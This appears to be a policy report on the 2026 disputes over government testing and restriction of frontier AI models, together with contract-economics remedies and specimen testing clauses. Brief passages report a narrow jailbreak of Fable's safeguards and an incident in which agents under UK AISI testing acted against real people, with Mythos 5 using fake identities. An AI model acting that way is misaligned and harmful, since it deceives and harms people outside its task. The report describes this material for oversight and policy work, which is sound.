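On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general use with stronger safeguards. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

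The government had a serious case for acting. Models of this class can find security flaws in software, and an attacker could use them against hospitals or payment networks. Officials had apparently heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The warning seems to have come from Amazon. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that the company had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An official who receives such a warning about a model already in public use has good reason to restrict access first and study the evidence afterwards. A senior official defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter, telling Axios that he was "fixing a problem".

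The restrictions were also temporary. Commerce first let Anthropic redeploy Mythos on a limited basis, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted all the controls on 30 June, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration's AI policy, concedes that the administration's actions against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

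Anthropic argued that the danger was small. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do this just as well. If so, the government was treating similar models differently.

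Other critics objected to how the government acted. The Brennan Center noted that the directive came before the testing process in that month's executive order could have started. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the government had shown it was willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". Some people wondered whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had played a part, but the administration's allies denied that it had.

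Both sides think the government should be able to block unsafe models, though Anthropic's support depends on a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process. They disagree about how dangerous Fable was and whether a letter that gives no reasons is an acceptable way to withdraw a product. Outsiders have heard Anthropic's technical argument about the danger in detail but almost nothing of the government's, so they could easily side with the company too quickly.

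Neither disagreement settles whether this was hold-up. Anthropic had already sunk a great deal into the models, including its work on government testing, when the government intervened. But the government imposed the controls through regulatory power, and the directive would have bound Anthropic just as firmly if it had never worked with a tester. There is also no sign that officials exploited secrets Anthropic had shared during testing, since the warning apparently came from Amazon.

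The terms on which Commerce lifted them are harder to judge. MeriTalk reported that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and expand its cooperation with the government. Better safeguards address the stated danger directly. Wider cooperation may too, for instance if Anthropic promised to report jailbreaks faster, but it could also include concessions that the company had refused before launch. A company whose best product has been off the market for two weeks will concede more than one that has not launched yet, and it would be hold-up if the government took advantage of that difference.

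CAISI, which did the testing, was part of the same department. While Lutnick was abroad, CAISI's director was holding technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios. If those meetings concerned Fable, the people who wanted access to Anthropic's next model were also advising on when the company could sell its current one. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Comparing a full list of what Anthropic agreed to with what CAISI had asked for before June would show whether the government gained anything unrelated to the jailbreak.

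### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

After 12 June, people in the industry wanted to know whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, found the answer in the news about OpenAI's next model. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

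The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI could hardly have felt free to refuse two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. In the government's defence, a short preview gives trusted organisations time to fix flaws in their software before attackers get the model, and 12 days is not a long wait. OpenAI agreed to the request. The risk-analysis firm RANE quotes it as saying that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access, but that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

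OpenAI had a launch plan, which made delay expensive, and the government got it to change that plan. This resembles the hold-up of a lab before a launch, except that officials seem to have wanted the delay itself, whereas in hold-up the stronger party threatens a delay to get something else. There are also no reports that OpenAI gave anything up to end the delay.

The officials' power didn't come from the launch plan either. If OpenAI had not yet chosen a date, it would have lost less from a limited preview and been more willing to agree. The request probably worked because OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic. Officials were using regulatory power without issuing an order. They treated the two rival labs equally, which also makes the security explanation for the June controls somewhat more believable, since a grudge against Anthropic would not easily explain what happened to OpenAI.

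### The request to keep models from UK AISI

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It had not given the model to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out before a release. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

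The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both labs not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request also covered three models the labs had launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

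On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the reported reversal meant that American developers could again give Britain early access without running afoul of the administration.

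The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That aim is sensible because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to organisations that have not fixed theirs yet, and every extra copy or account adds some risk of a leak. Officials might also have worried about the AI Security Institute's own security after July, when AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

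The senior official who explained the request to Politico also said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is harder to believe, because UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch in June and tested Astra in early September. Unless American testers had finished testing both models first, the policy was either newer or less consistent than the official claimed.

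Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported concern in Britain that only the United States would review frontier models in future. Another possibility is that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish the institute for publishing the July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used fake identities. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not explained the exclusion or linked it to those findings. The better explanation is that Anthropic was following the White House's wishes, as Politico's reporting suggests. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1.

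UK AISI lost access to new models after years of work on tests and on learning how the labs' models behave. But the White House's influence was over the labs, so its request would have worked just as well against a new institute. There are also no reports that Washington asked Britain for anything in return. The day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to say in a speech that labs could not be left to regulate themselves, so Britain does not seem to have regained access by keeping quiet about regulation. It could still have made a private concession on another subject.

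UK AISI's earlier investments affected how much it lost, but they did not give the US government its power. Even a well-drafted British agreement with a lab would not have prevented the loss unless the lab had been willing to defy its own government.

### Verdicts

The table applies the three questions to each episode. It lists the June controls twice because the government may have had different motives for imposing them and for setting the terms of their removal. The lab or institute may still have a legitimate grievance in episodes classified as regulatory power. Unpredictable orders can discourage investment as much as hold-up does, but a better testing agreement would not prevent such orders.

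| Episode | Something specific already sunk? | Terms changed afterwards? | Would the pressure have failed otherwise? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM and Fisher Body, 1925–26 | Yes, by GM | Disputed: Fisher would not adjust | Probably, if Fisher was making a demand | Possible hold-up | Low |
| UK AISI's access, 2024–25 | Yes, by UK AISI | Unclear, since few terms were public | Probably not | Weak starting position | Low |
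| OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, renegotiated by May 2026 | Yes, by both labs | Yes | Unknown without the texts | Change of policy; hold-up possible | Low |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, February 2026 | Probably, by Anthropic | The Pentagon demanded it; Anthropic refused | Partly | Attempted hold-up, backed by government power | Medium |
| Export controls imposed, 12 June 2026 | Yes, by Anthropic | Yes | No | Regulatory power | High; medium that the security concern was sincere |
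| Terms for lifting the controls, 30 June 2026 | Yes, by Anthropic | Yes | Unknown without a list of concessions | Mainly security; some hold-up possible | Low |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July 2026 | Yes, OpenAI's launch plan | Yes | No | Regulatory power, used informally | Medium to high |
| White House request on UK AISI, September to October 2026 | Yes, by UK AISI | Yes | No | A third party's power over the labs, with a plausible security motive | Medium |

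## Choosing contract terms: duration, options, defaults and renegotiation

A better testing agreement can do little against regulatory power, but it could help when a lab trims a test after the testers have prepared for it, or when testers ask for more as a launch date approaches. Economists have proposed several contract terms for these situations, most of which improve what the party that invested would get if later talks broke down. The terms work fully only if someone can enforce them, and most memoranda are not enforceable.

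The earlier example shows what each contract term could achieve. Tests tailored to one lab's models cost the government $160,000 and are worth $240,000 if the lab cooperates or $40,000 if it doesn't. Bargaining over access after building the tests would leave the government with $140,000, which is less than they cost, so it does not build them.

### A longer agreement

A long agreement settles the terms before either side depends on the other. The best-known evidence is Joskow's (1987) study of 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities, *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*. He found strong support for the theory that companies commit to longer contracts at signing when their investments are more specific to the relationship, for example when the power station stands at the mouth of the mine.

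Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) found much the same in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*. Contracts ran longer when mines had made specific investments in reserves and utilities had built generating units for a particular coal.

Companies choose their investments and their contracts together, which weakens both studies. A utility may build a more specialised plant because it has a long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, got around this by studying how American utilities bought coal before and after a 1990 clean-air law, and also found wide support for the theory. The law changed how specific the utilities' investments were for reasons unrelated to their contracts. The three studies show that companies use long contracts where the theory predicts they will, but not how much hold-up those contracts prevented.

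A testing agreement may not need to last very long. Suppose the government's tests will work for three of the lab's launches and are worth 8 at each. The government can still salvage 4 if it gives up on the lab before the last launch. The agreement guarantees access for some of the launches, and the two sides bargain over the rest.

| Launches guaranteed | Value guaranteed | From bargaining over the rest | Total | After paying 16 |
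|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 14 | −2 |
| One | 8 | 10 | 18 | +2 |
| Two | 16 | 6 | 22 | +6 |
| Three | 24 | 0 | 24 | +8 |

In this invented case, a commitment covering a single launch is enough to make the tests worth building. A drafter who cannot get a three-year commitment should still ask for one that covers the next model.

Coal contracts can run for decades because coal hardly changes. A testing agreement that names a particular model is useless within a year, so testing agreements have to cover whatever the lab builds next. But a long contract can bind both sides to terms that no longer suit them, as may have happened to General Motors and Fisher Body.

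### An option on access

Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different solution in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (1995). Their contract lets the seller choose whether to deliver, and fixes one payment for delivery and another for no delivery. According to the lecture notes *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005), the model depends on a court being able to tell whether the seller refused to deliver or the buyer refused to accept. The court doesn't need to know what the goods were worth or what anyone had invested.

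In a testing agreement, the government would hold the option to call for a fixed period of access on listed terms, and the lab would have to provide it. If the option is enforceable, the lab has nothing left to bargain over, so the government can count on the full 24. It invests 16 and keeps 8.

The lab gets nothing from this arrangement, although it would also get nothing if the government never built the tests. To give the lab a reason to sign, the parties can attach a price to the option. For example, if the government has to hold a testing slot open for the lab when it uses the option, and this costs it 3, it still keeps 5. Any price below 8 would leave the government better off than not investing. The parties need to fix the price before the government spends anything.

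### A default to bargain from

An option on three weeks of access is less useful if the model turns out to need four. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) shows that a simple contract can give the right incentive to invest even when nobody knows in advance how much trade will be needed. The parties agree on a fixed quantity and a price. One of them invests, both learn what they need, and they renegotiate. The agreed quantity is the default if the talks fail.

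Suppose the government can improve its tests so that each week of testing produces one more unit of value. The next model is equally likely to need two or four weeks of testing, so the improvement is worth three units on average. The agreement guarantees three weeks.

If the model needs four weeks of testing, the government has a right to three of them and must bargain for the fourth. It gets 3 from the guaranteed weeks and half of the remaining 1, for a total of 3.5 out of a possible 4. Edlin and Reichelstein call the half it loses a "holdup tax".

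If the model needs only two weeks of testing, the lab wants to buy back the third. The improvement has made that week worth 1 more to the government, so the lab has to offer more for it. But the joint gain from cancelling the week also shrinks by 1, and the government bears half of that loss. The government therefore gains 2.5 from an improvement that contributed only 2, and the extra 0.5 is a "breach subsidy".

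The tax and the subsidy cancel out, so the government receives 3 on average, which equals what the improvement is worth. Without any guaranteed weeks, it would receive half of 2 or half of 4, an average of 1.5, and would reject every improvement that cost more than that.

The calculation works for any fixed split of the gains, so a drafter does not have to predict which party will have more bargaining power. But it assumes *specific performance*, meaning that a court orders the parties to do what they promised. Edlin and Reichelstein note that the court then only has to observe delivery and payment. If the court instead awards money for the lost benefit, it has to estimate what the victim lost, and the best default depends on bargaining power.

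Two of these assumptions fit testing badly. The lab can't easily buy back an unwanted week when no money changes hands, and courts rarely order the US government to perform a contract. Still, an agreement that doesn't specify the length of a test in effect sets the default at zero weeks, the worst length for the testers.

### Deposits and other hostages

Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) explains how a party can make a promise believable by handing over what he called a hostage, something it will lose if it breaks the promise. In business, the hostage may be a cash deposit or a specialised asset that the party pays for itself.

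A deposit has to be larger than what the depositor would gain by breaking the promise, but that gain may be far less than the other side's loss. In the earlier example, when the lab cut a test from three weeks to one, it gained 3 and the government lost 10. A deposit of 4 would deter the lab if it were certain to be caught. If it had an even chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed 6.

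Whoever holds a hostage, such as a deposit, may be tempted to invent a reason to keep it. Williamson's solution was to choose a hostage that its owner values and the holder does not. Testers could arrange for a lab's forfeited deposit to go to a research charity, so that they gain nothing by accusing the lab of delivering late.

This remedy is hard to apply to a government, because officials don't lose their own money and an agency may have no authority to put public funds at risk. The government can give up something other than money. For example, it could agree that if a test overruns, the lab may launch and tell the public that the agreed testing period is over. The testers would then lose their power to embarrass the lab for launching early.

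### Sharing the cost at the start

A lab can also pay part of the cost before bargaining begins. In the main example, the lab gains 10 from bargaining once the tests exist. If it pays half of the cost of 16 in advance, the government has a net gain of 6 and the lab a net gain of 2. The tests get built even though the parties haven't agreed on anything about access.

An experiment suggests that the timing of such a payment matters. In *Contracts and Capacity Investment in Supply Chains* (Davis and Leider, 2015), participants playing retailers and suppliers bargained over a contract, and the supplier then decided whether to pay for extra capacity. Three of the contracts on offer could in theory have produced the best level of investment, but the most successful in practice was one in which the retailer promised a fixed fee, due when the supplier invested.

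The participants also tended to settle on a wholesale price in the middle of the possible range and neglect the other terms, including the one meant to encourage investment. Officials and labs could do the same by haggling over the number of weeks until it looks fair and barely discussing who pays for preparation.

A tester whose salary comes from the lab under test has an obvious conflict of interest, so contributions in kind from the lab are safer than money. The lab could build the adapter for its own interface, which would spare the government one of its most lab-specific expenses. The testers should get the adapter's source code, or the lab will control what they can see.

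### When a contract does no better than none

The tailored tests in these examples benefit the party that pays for them. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, instead studied cooperative investments, which directly benefit the other party. They found that if an investment is cooperative enough and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, even the best contract is no better than having none.

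Suppose a lab can spend 16 preparing a version of its model without safeguards, and the version would be worth 24 to the testers. Assume for now that the lab has no use for this version and that the testers have no use for an unprepared one. The government can reward the lab with benefits such as clearances or threat information, which appear in the table as a payment.

| What the parties agree beforehand | Lab's result if it prepares the version | Lab's result if it doesn't | Does it prepare? |
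|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 − 16 = −4 | 0 | No |
| The government pays 20 for "the model" | 20 − 16 = 4 | 20 | No |
| The government may buy at 20 or refuse, and nobody can renegotiate | 20 − 16 = 4 | 0 | Yes |
| The government may buy at 20 or refuse, and the parties can renegotiate | 12 − 16 = −4 | 0 | No |

Without an agreement, the lab recovers only half of the 24. A fixed payment does not help, because no court can tell that an unprepared version is inadequate, so the lab can hand one over and still collect 20.

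Letting the government refuse would solve this if the parties could commit never to renegotiate, since the government would pay 20 for a well-prepared version and nothing for a bad one. But once the lab has spent 16 on preparing the version, the government can refuse it at 20 and offer 12. The lab accepts because the 16 is already spent. The lab expects this, so it does not prepare the version. If the parties had promised never to renegotiate, they would both want to break that promise once the government had refused, because a deal at 12 is better for both than no deal.

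The last row of the table depends on the lab believing the government's refusal. If the option stays open, the lab can wait, because the government would rather pay 20 than lose something worth 24. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* focuses on buyers who threaten to refuse a worthwhile trade to get better terms. It models such threats differently and concludes that a buyer's option can produce the best outcome after all. The dispute matters in practice because an option that stays open until the last day of the testing period makes an early refusal look like a bluff.

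The result also depends on what the buyer and seller are assumed to know. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, changed those assumptions and found that contracts are generally valuable in the same setting. The choice of damages matters too. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (1999) finds that reliance damages, which repay what the injured party spent, are the best rule for cooperative investments and give an efficient outcome if the parties can renegotiate.

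In the example, under such a rule, a government that refused the prepared version would have to refund the lab's 16. If it then bargained for the version and got half of the 24, it would be 4 worse off than if it had never dealt with the lab. Buying at 20 leaves it 4 better off, so it buys. Because the lab can expect to recover its costs, it prepares the version. The rule requires someone to check that the lab spent 16.

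### Which testing investments are cooperative

Few of the investments in testing are purely cooperative, meaning that they benefit only the other party. A lab uses a version of its model without safeguards for its own safety tests, so it would pay for much of the work anyway. A government that helps a lab fix its safeguards also makes its own citizens safer. The table sorts the main investments by who benefits directly.

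| Investment | Who benefits directly | How much an access contract helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored tests and an adapter, built by the government | The government | A lot |
| Slack in the launch schedule, left by the lab | The lab, since a delay then costs it less | A lot, if the contract fixes an end date |
| A version without safeguards | Both | Somewhat |
| A secure room for the lab's model | Both: it protects the lab's secrets and lets the government test | Somewhat |
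| Documentation, tools and logs for outside testers | Mainly the government | Little |
| Engineers' time spent explaining the model | Mainly the government | Little |
| The testers' search for weaknesses in safeguards | Mainly the lab, and the public | Little |

Contracts can therefore protect the testers' preparation fairly well, but they are a poor way to get the parties to help each other. A lab can comply with every access term while its engineers take three days to answer each question. Reimbursing the cost of such help is more promising than specifying its quality.

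### What happens when people use these contracts

Standard theory assumes that people renegotiate whenever they would gain from it. It therefore predicts that, if renegotiation is possible, an option contract makes no difference to investments that benefit the other party. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) tested this prediction with 960 participants and found that people invested significantly more with an option contract than with no contract.

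Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a contract may serve as a *reference point*, an idea that Oliver Hart and John Moore put forward in 2008. People judge what they get by what the contract led them to expect. If the contract allows several outcomes, each side may hope for the one that suits it best and feel cheated by anything less. Someone who feels cheated may do the job badly in ways that a court cannot punish.

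Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this idea with students in Zurich. Buyers chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible one with a range of prices, and sellers competed for the contract in an auction. The seller's costs then turned out to be low (80% of the time) or high. Under a flexible contract, the buyer picked a price from the range. A rigid contract allowed no trade if costs were high. Finally, the seller chose between normal and low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 more than normal quality and was worth 40 less to the buyer, so a purely selfish seller would never have chosen it.

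| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when costs were high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit overall | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit overall | 18.1 | 27.2 |

In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, sellers with flexible contracts were paid more but did worse work. Buyers earned more from rigid contracts, even though these ruled out trade a fifth of the time. Fehr and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on the numbers chosen for the experiment, and flexible contracts would earn buyers more if high costs were common enough.

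When the highest possible price under a flexible contract fell from 140 to 95, the buyer had only one price available if costs were high, and the share of normal quality in those cases rose from 70% to 95%. A narrower range might also help in a testing agreement, since "two to four weeks" leaves less room for disappointment than "sufficient time".

The advantage of rigid contracts also depended on competition. When a random device set the terms instead of an auction, the rate of normal quality under rigid contracts fell to 84%, and buyers no longer earned significantly more from them. This weakens the case for rigid terms in testing agreements, because labs do not bid against each other to be tested by a government.

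Bartling and Schmidt (2012) give a more hopeful answer in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*. In their experiment, a buyer and seller agreed on delivery on Wednesday, knowing there was a 60% chance that another day would turn out to be right. Delivery was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on the wrong day. The seller could ask for more money to change the day. A second group bargained over the same gains, with the same payoffs if they failed to agree, but had never signed a contract.

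In the experiment, sellers who had signed a contract asked for markups 45% lower than those who had not. The contract had not changed anyone's bargaining position, so it must have changed what people thought was fair to ask for. Competition at the signing stage did not strengthen the effect. But all these contracts would have been carried out if the talks failed, so the experiment does not show whether an unenforceable memorandum would restrain anyone as much.

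The evidence on flexibility is mixed. Erlei and Reinhold, in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, reran the Zurich experiment and also assigned some contracts instead of letting buyers choose. Bartling and Schmidt say the comparison supported their suspicion that sellers react partly to what a buyer's choice of contract reveals about the buyer's intentions. They also describe an experiment by Brandts, Charness and Ellman in which buyers and sellers could talk freely. In that experiment, flexible contracts were much more efficient than rigid ones, and people chose them considerably more often. Labs and testers do talk, so the case for rigid terms is weaker than the first Zurich results suggest.

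A rigid contract that can be revised is a compromise between rigid and flexible terms. *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2014) reports an experiment in which buyers could replace a contract after learning the seller's costs, without the seller's consent. Buyers did best with a rigid contract that they revised only when costs were high. These revisions made trade possible, and although some sellers still chose low quality, the gains from trade were similar to those under a flexible contract. When buyers instead used this power to cut the price for their own benefit, many sellers responded with low quality. A testing agreement could likewise set exact terms and allow changes only for reasons both sides listed in advance.

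### Can anyone verify "adequate access"?

A drafter should replace words such as "adequate", "timely" and "reasonable" with things that somebody can count, so that a court can easily decide whether a lab complied. For example, a court can decide whether a named version arrived on 3 March, with two listed filters switched off, and answered 10,000 requests a day. To decide whether the lab gave testers "adequate access", it would need experts to reconstruct how a model behaved two years earlier, and they would disagree.

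The things worth counting also change over time. An agreement written for chatbots might guarantee a number of questions a day, which means little when the test involves an AI agent working on one task for several days. The main agreement should contain the terms that rarely need updating, such as notice periods and how to settle disputes. The technical terms can go in a short annex that the parties can replace for each new model. If they cannot agree on a new annex, the old one should stay in force so that the testers still have agreed terms to rely on.

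| Remedy | What someone must verify | Will it survive a new model? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer agreement | That a model is covered | Yes, if it covers models by capability and not by name | Worth having for even one more launch |
| Option on access | That the lab delivered the listed items on time | Yes, with a new annex | The best protection for tailored tests |
| Default terms | Days, requests and version | Yes, though old terms fit new models less well | Cheap, and may help even in a memorandum |
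| Deposit | Late or missing delivery | Yes | Suits the lab's promises better than the government's |
| Cost sharing and refunds | Who spent what | Yes, with new accounts each time | The best choice for cooperative work, with safeguards for independence |

A government that can get only one of these terms should probably ask for the option. A lab should prioritize a fixed end date, since delay is its main risk. The two terms work well together because each side gives up the threat the other fears most.

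### Specimen clauses

The clauses below are a starting point for lawyers, and the numbers are suggestions. Fifteen working days is enough for a standard round of testing as UK AISI has described it. With the extension, the whole test takes 28 calendar days, which fits within the 30 days that the American executive order allows if the lab releases the model to partners and the public on the same day.

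| Clause | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| **Coverage.** This agreement lasts three years. It covers every model that the lab plans to release and that beats the lab's best public model on any test listed in the annex. | The next model falls outside the agreement, and the testers' preparation is wasted. |
| **Notice and delivery.** The lab will give 60 days' notice of a launch and deliver the model 30 days before it. For each day the model is late, the lab will either postpone the launch by a day or state publicly that it shortened the test. | The lab agrees to a full test and then leaves no time for it. |
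| **Right to access.** If the testers ask in writing, the lab will provide 15 working days of access to the version in the annex, with the listed safeguards off and the listed logs on. | The lab demands new concessions after the government has built its tests. |
| **Default terms.** If the parties have not agreed on a new annex by the delivery date, the last one applies. | A gap in the terms lets the lab decide alone. |
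| **End of testing.** Testing ends after 15 working days. The testers may extend it once, by five working days, if they give the lab a written finding of a kind listed in the annex. The lab may then launch. | Testers use the launch date to extract something else. |
| **No changes during a test.** From delivery until launch, neither side may ask to change the terms, except to fix a security problem. Any change must be offered to every other lab that has an agreement. | One side reopens the terms when the other is weakest. Having to offer the same change to everyone makes a private deal expensive. |
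| **Costs.** The lab will build the connection to its interface and give the testers the source code. A party that leaves during a test will refund the other's documented costs for that model, up to an agreed limit. | Nobody does work that mainly helps the other side. |
| **Deposit.** The lab will place an agreed sum with a third party. If the referee finds that it failed to deliver an item in the annex, part of the sum goes to a named charity. | Small cuts in access cost the lab nothing. |
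| **Publication.** The lab has five working days to mark trade secrets in a draft report. The testers will remove those and may publish the rest after launch. If the lab does not reply in time, they may publish the draft. | The lab blocks an unwelcome report by objecting to everything or by never answering. |
| **Referee.** A technical expert named at signing will decide within two working days whether the lab has delivered what the annex lists. Both sides will follow the decision until the test ends. | The model is public, and perhaps obsolete, before a court can rule. |

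An American agency can generally commit only money that Congress has already provided, so the refund clause has to limit refunds to what the agency's budget can cover.

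## Judging whether repeated dealing is enough

Few testing agreements are known to contain enforceable terms like these, yet labs still hand over models and governments still send back findings. One reason may be that each side expects to need the other again. A *relational contract* is an understanding that both sides keep because they value future dealings, not because a court would enforce it.

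### How manufacturers managed without courts

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, described how little American manufacturers relied on contract law. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly from companies with plants in Wisconsin. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelled orders expected to be able to cancel if they paid the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, though the law would also have made them pay the seller's expected profit. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations.

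One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 60% to 75% of the sampled orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract. It printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not salvage the material afterwards, so it regularly made relationship-specific investments without legal protection.

Macaulay's explanation was that sellers wanted repeat orders, dissatisfied customers talked to other buyers, and a salesman and a purchasing agent might have known each other for 5 to 25 years. One purchasing agent told him that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again.

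Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased. In his study, a buyer could usually check whether a product met its specification, but a lab and a testing centre can disagree in good faith about whether access was good enough. Some of his interviewees did insist on careful contracts, including two sales managers at makers of special industrial machines, who said they could take no chances because each machine tied up so much of their firm's capital. A frontier model is more like one of those machines than an order of packaging.

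### When a promise enforces itself

Economists have since worked out when such promises should hold. In its simplest form, the condition is:

*G* ≤ *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

*G* is the one-time gain from breaking the promise. A lab might save engineering time by trimming a test, and a government might extract a concession by delaying a launch. *V* is what each later round of cooperation is worth to the same party, where a round is one model release. A lab gets advice on its safeguards and can tell customers that a government tested its model. A government gets an early look at the next model. The discount factor, *d*, is today's value of one unit of benefit in the next round.

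The right-hand side adds up what all the later rounds are worth today. The next round is worth *dV*, the one after that *d*²*V*, and so on. If *d* is 0.9, the total is 9*V*, so breaking the promise is worthwhile only if it gains more than nine times the value of a round.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, derive a similar condition using an interest rate. In their model, once a party breaks its word, the two make no more informal deals and bargain afresh each time. *V* is therefore the difference in value between a round of cooperation and a round of that bargaining. This weakens a government's position if its testers would accept whatever access a lab offered even after the lab had cheated them, because the lab would then lose little by cheating.

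In this model, a fixed payment can shift value to whichever side has too little to lose, so only the two sides' combined temptation to break the agreement matters. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) generalised the theory and showed that parties who can pay each other lose nothing by using the same terms in every round. Labs and testing centres are not known to pay each other, so each side must individually have enough to lose.

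The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose there is a 20% chance each round that a change of leadership ends the understanding. Then *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the limit falls from 9*V* to about 2.6*V*.

In an earlier example, a lab gained 3 by cutting a test from three weeks to one. The table shows whether the lab would keep its promise if each later round were worth 1 to it.

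| Chance per round that the understanding ends | *d* | Largest temptation it withstands | Lab tempted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 9.0 | Keeps its promise |
| 5% | 0.86 | 5.9 | Keeps its promise |
| 10% | 0.81 | 4.3 | Keeps its promise |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2.6 | Breaks it |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.8 | Breaks it |

Even a 5% risk removes about a third of the protection.

The 20% is the chance in each round that a new director takes over and drops the old promises. This is lower than the chance of getting a new director, since many honour what their predecessors agreed. If the director changed in half of all rounds and 40% of new directors dropped the old promises, the risk would be 20%. A testing centre may be unable to stop ministers from replacing its director, but it can make new directors less likely to drop promises by writing them down and keeping the career staff who remember them.

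### Leadership and reporting lines at the American centre

The American centre has had three names since 2023, but the changes in its leadership matter more. In April 2026 it lost a director within days of his arrival. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press report on the centre.

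It has also become less clear whom the centre answers to. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

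Between April and October, a lab could have named at least six people as the one whose assurances counted: Kratsios, Cairncross, the centre's three heads, and Jay Clayton, whom Trump made his AI czar in October.

The new arrangement might make some promises more reliable, because White House officials are better placed than a NIST director to restrain agencies with powers such as export controls. Some people quoted by the Associated Press also thought it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared political interference and worried that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. The danger for a lab is that the people who judge its model will work more closely with those who can pressure the lab. Cairncross's office asked labs in September to withhold models from Britain.

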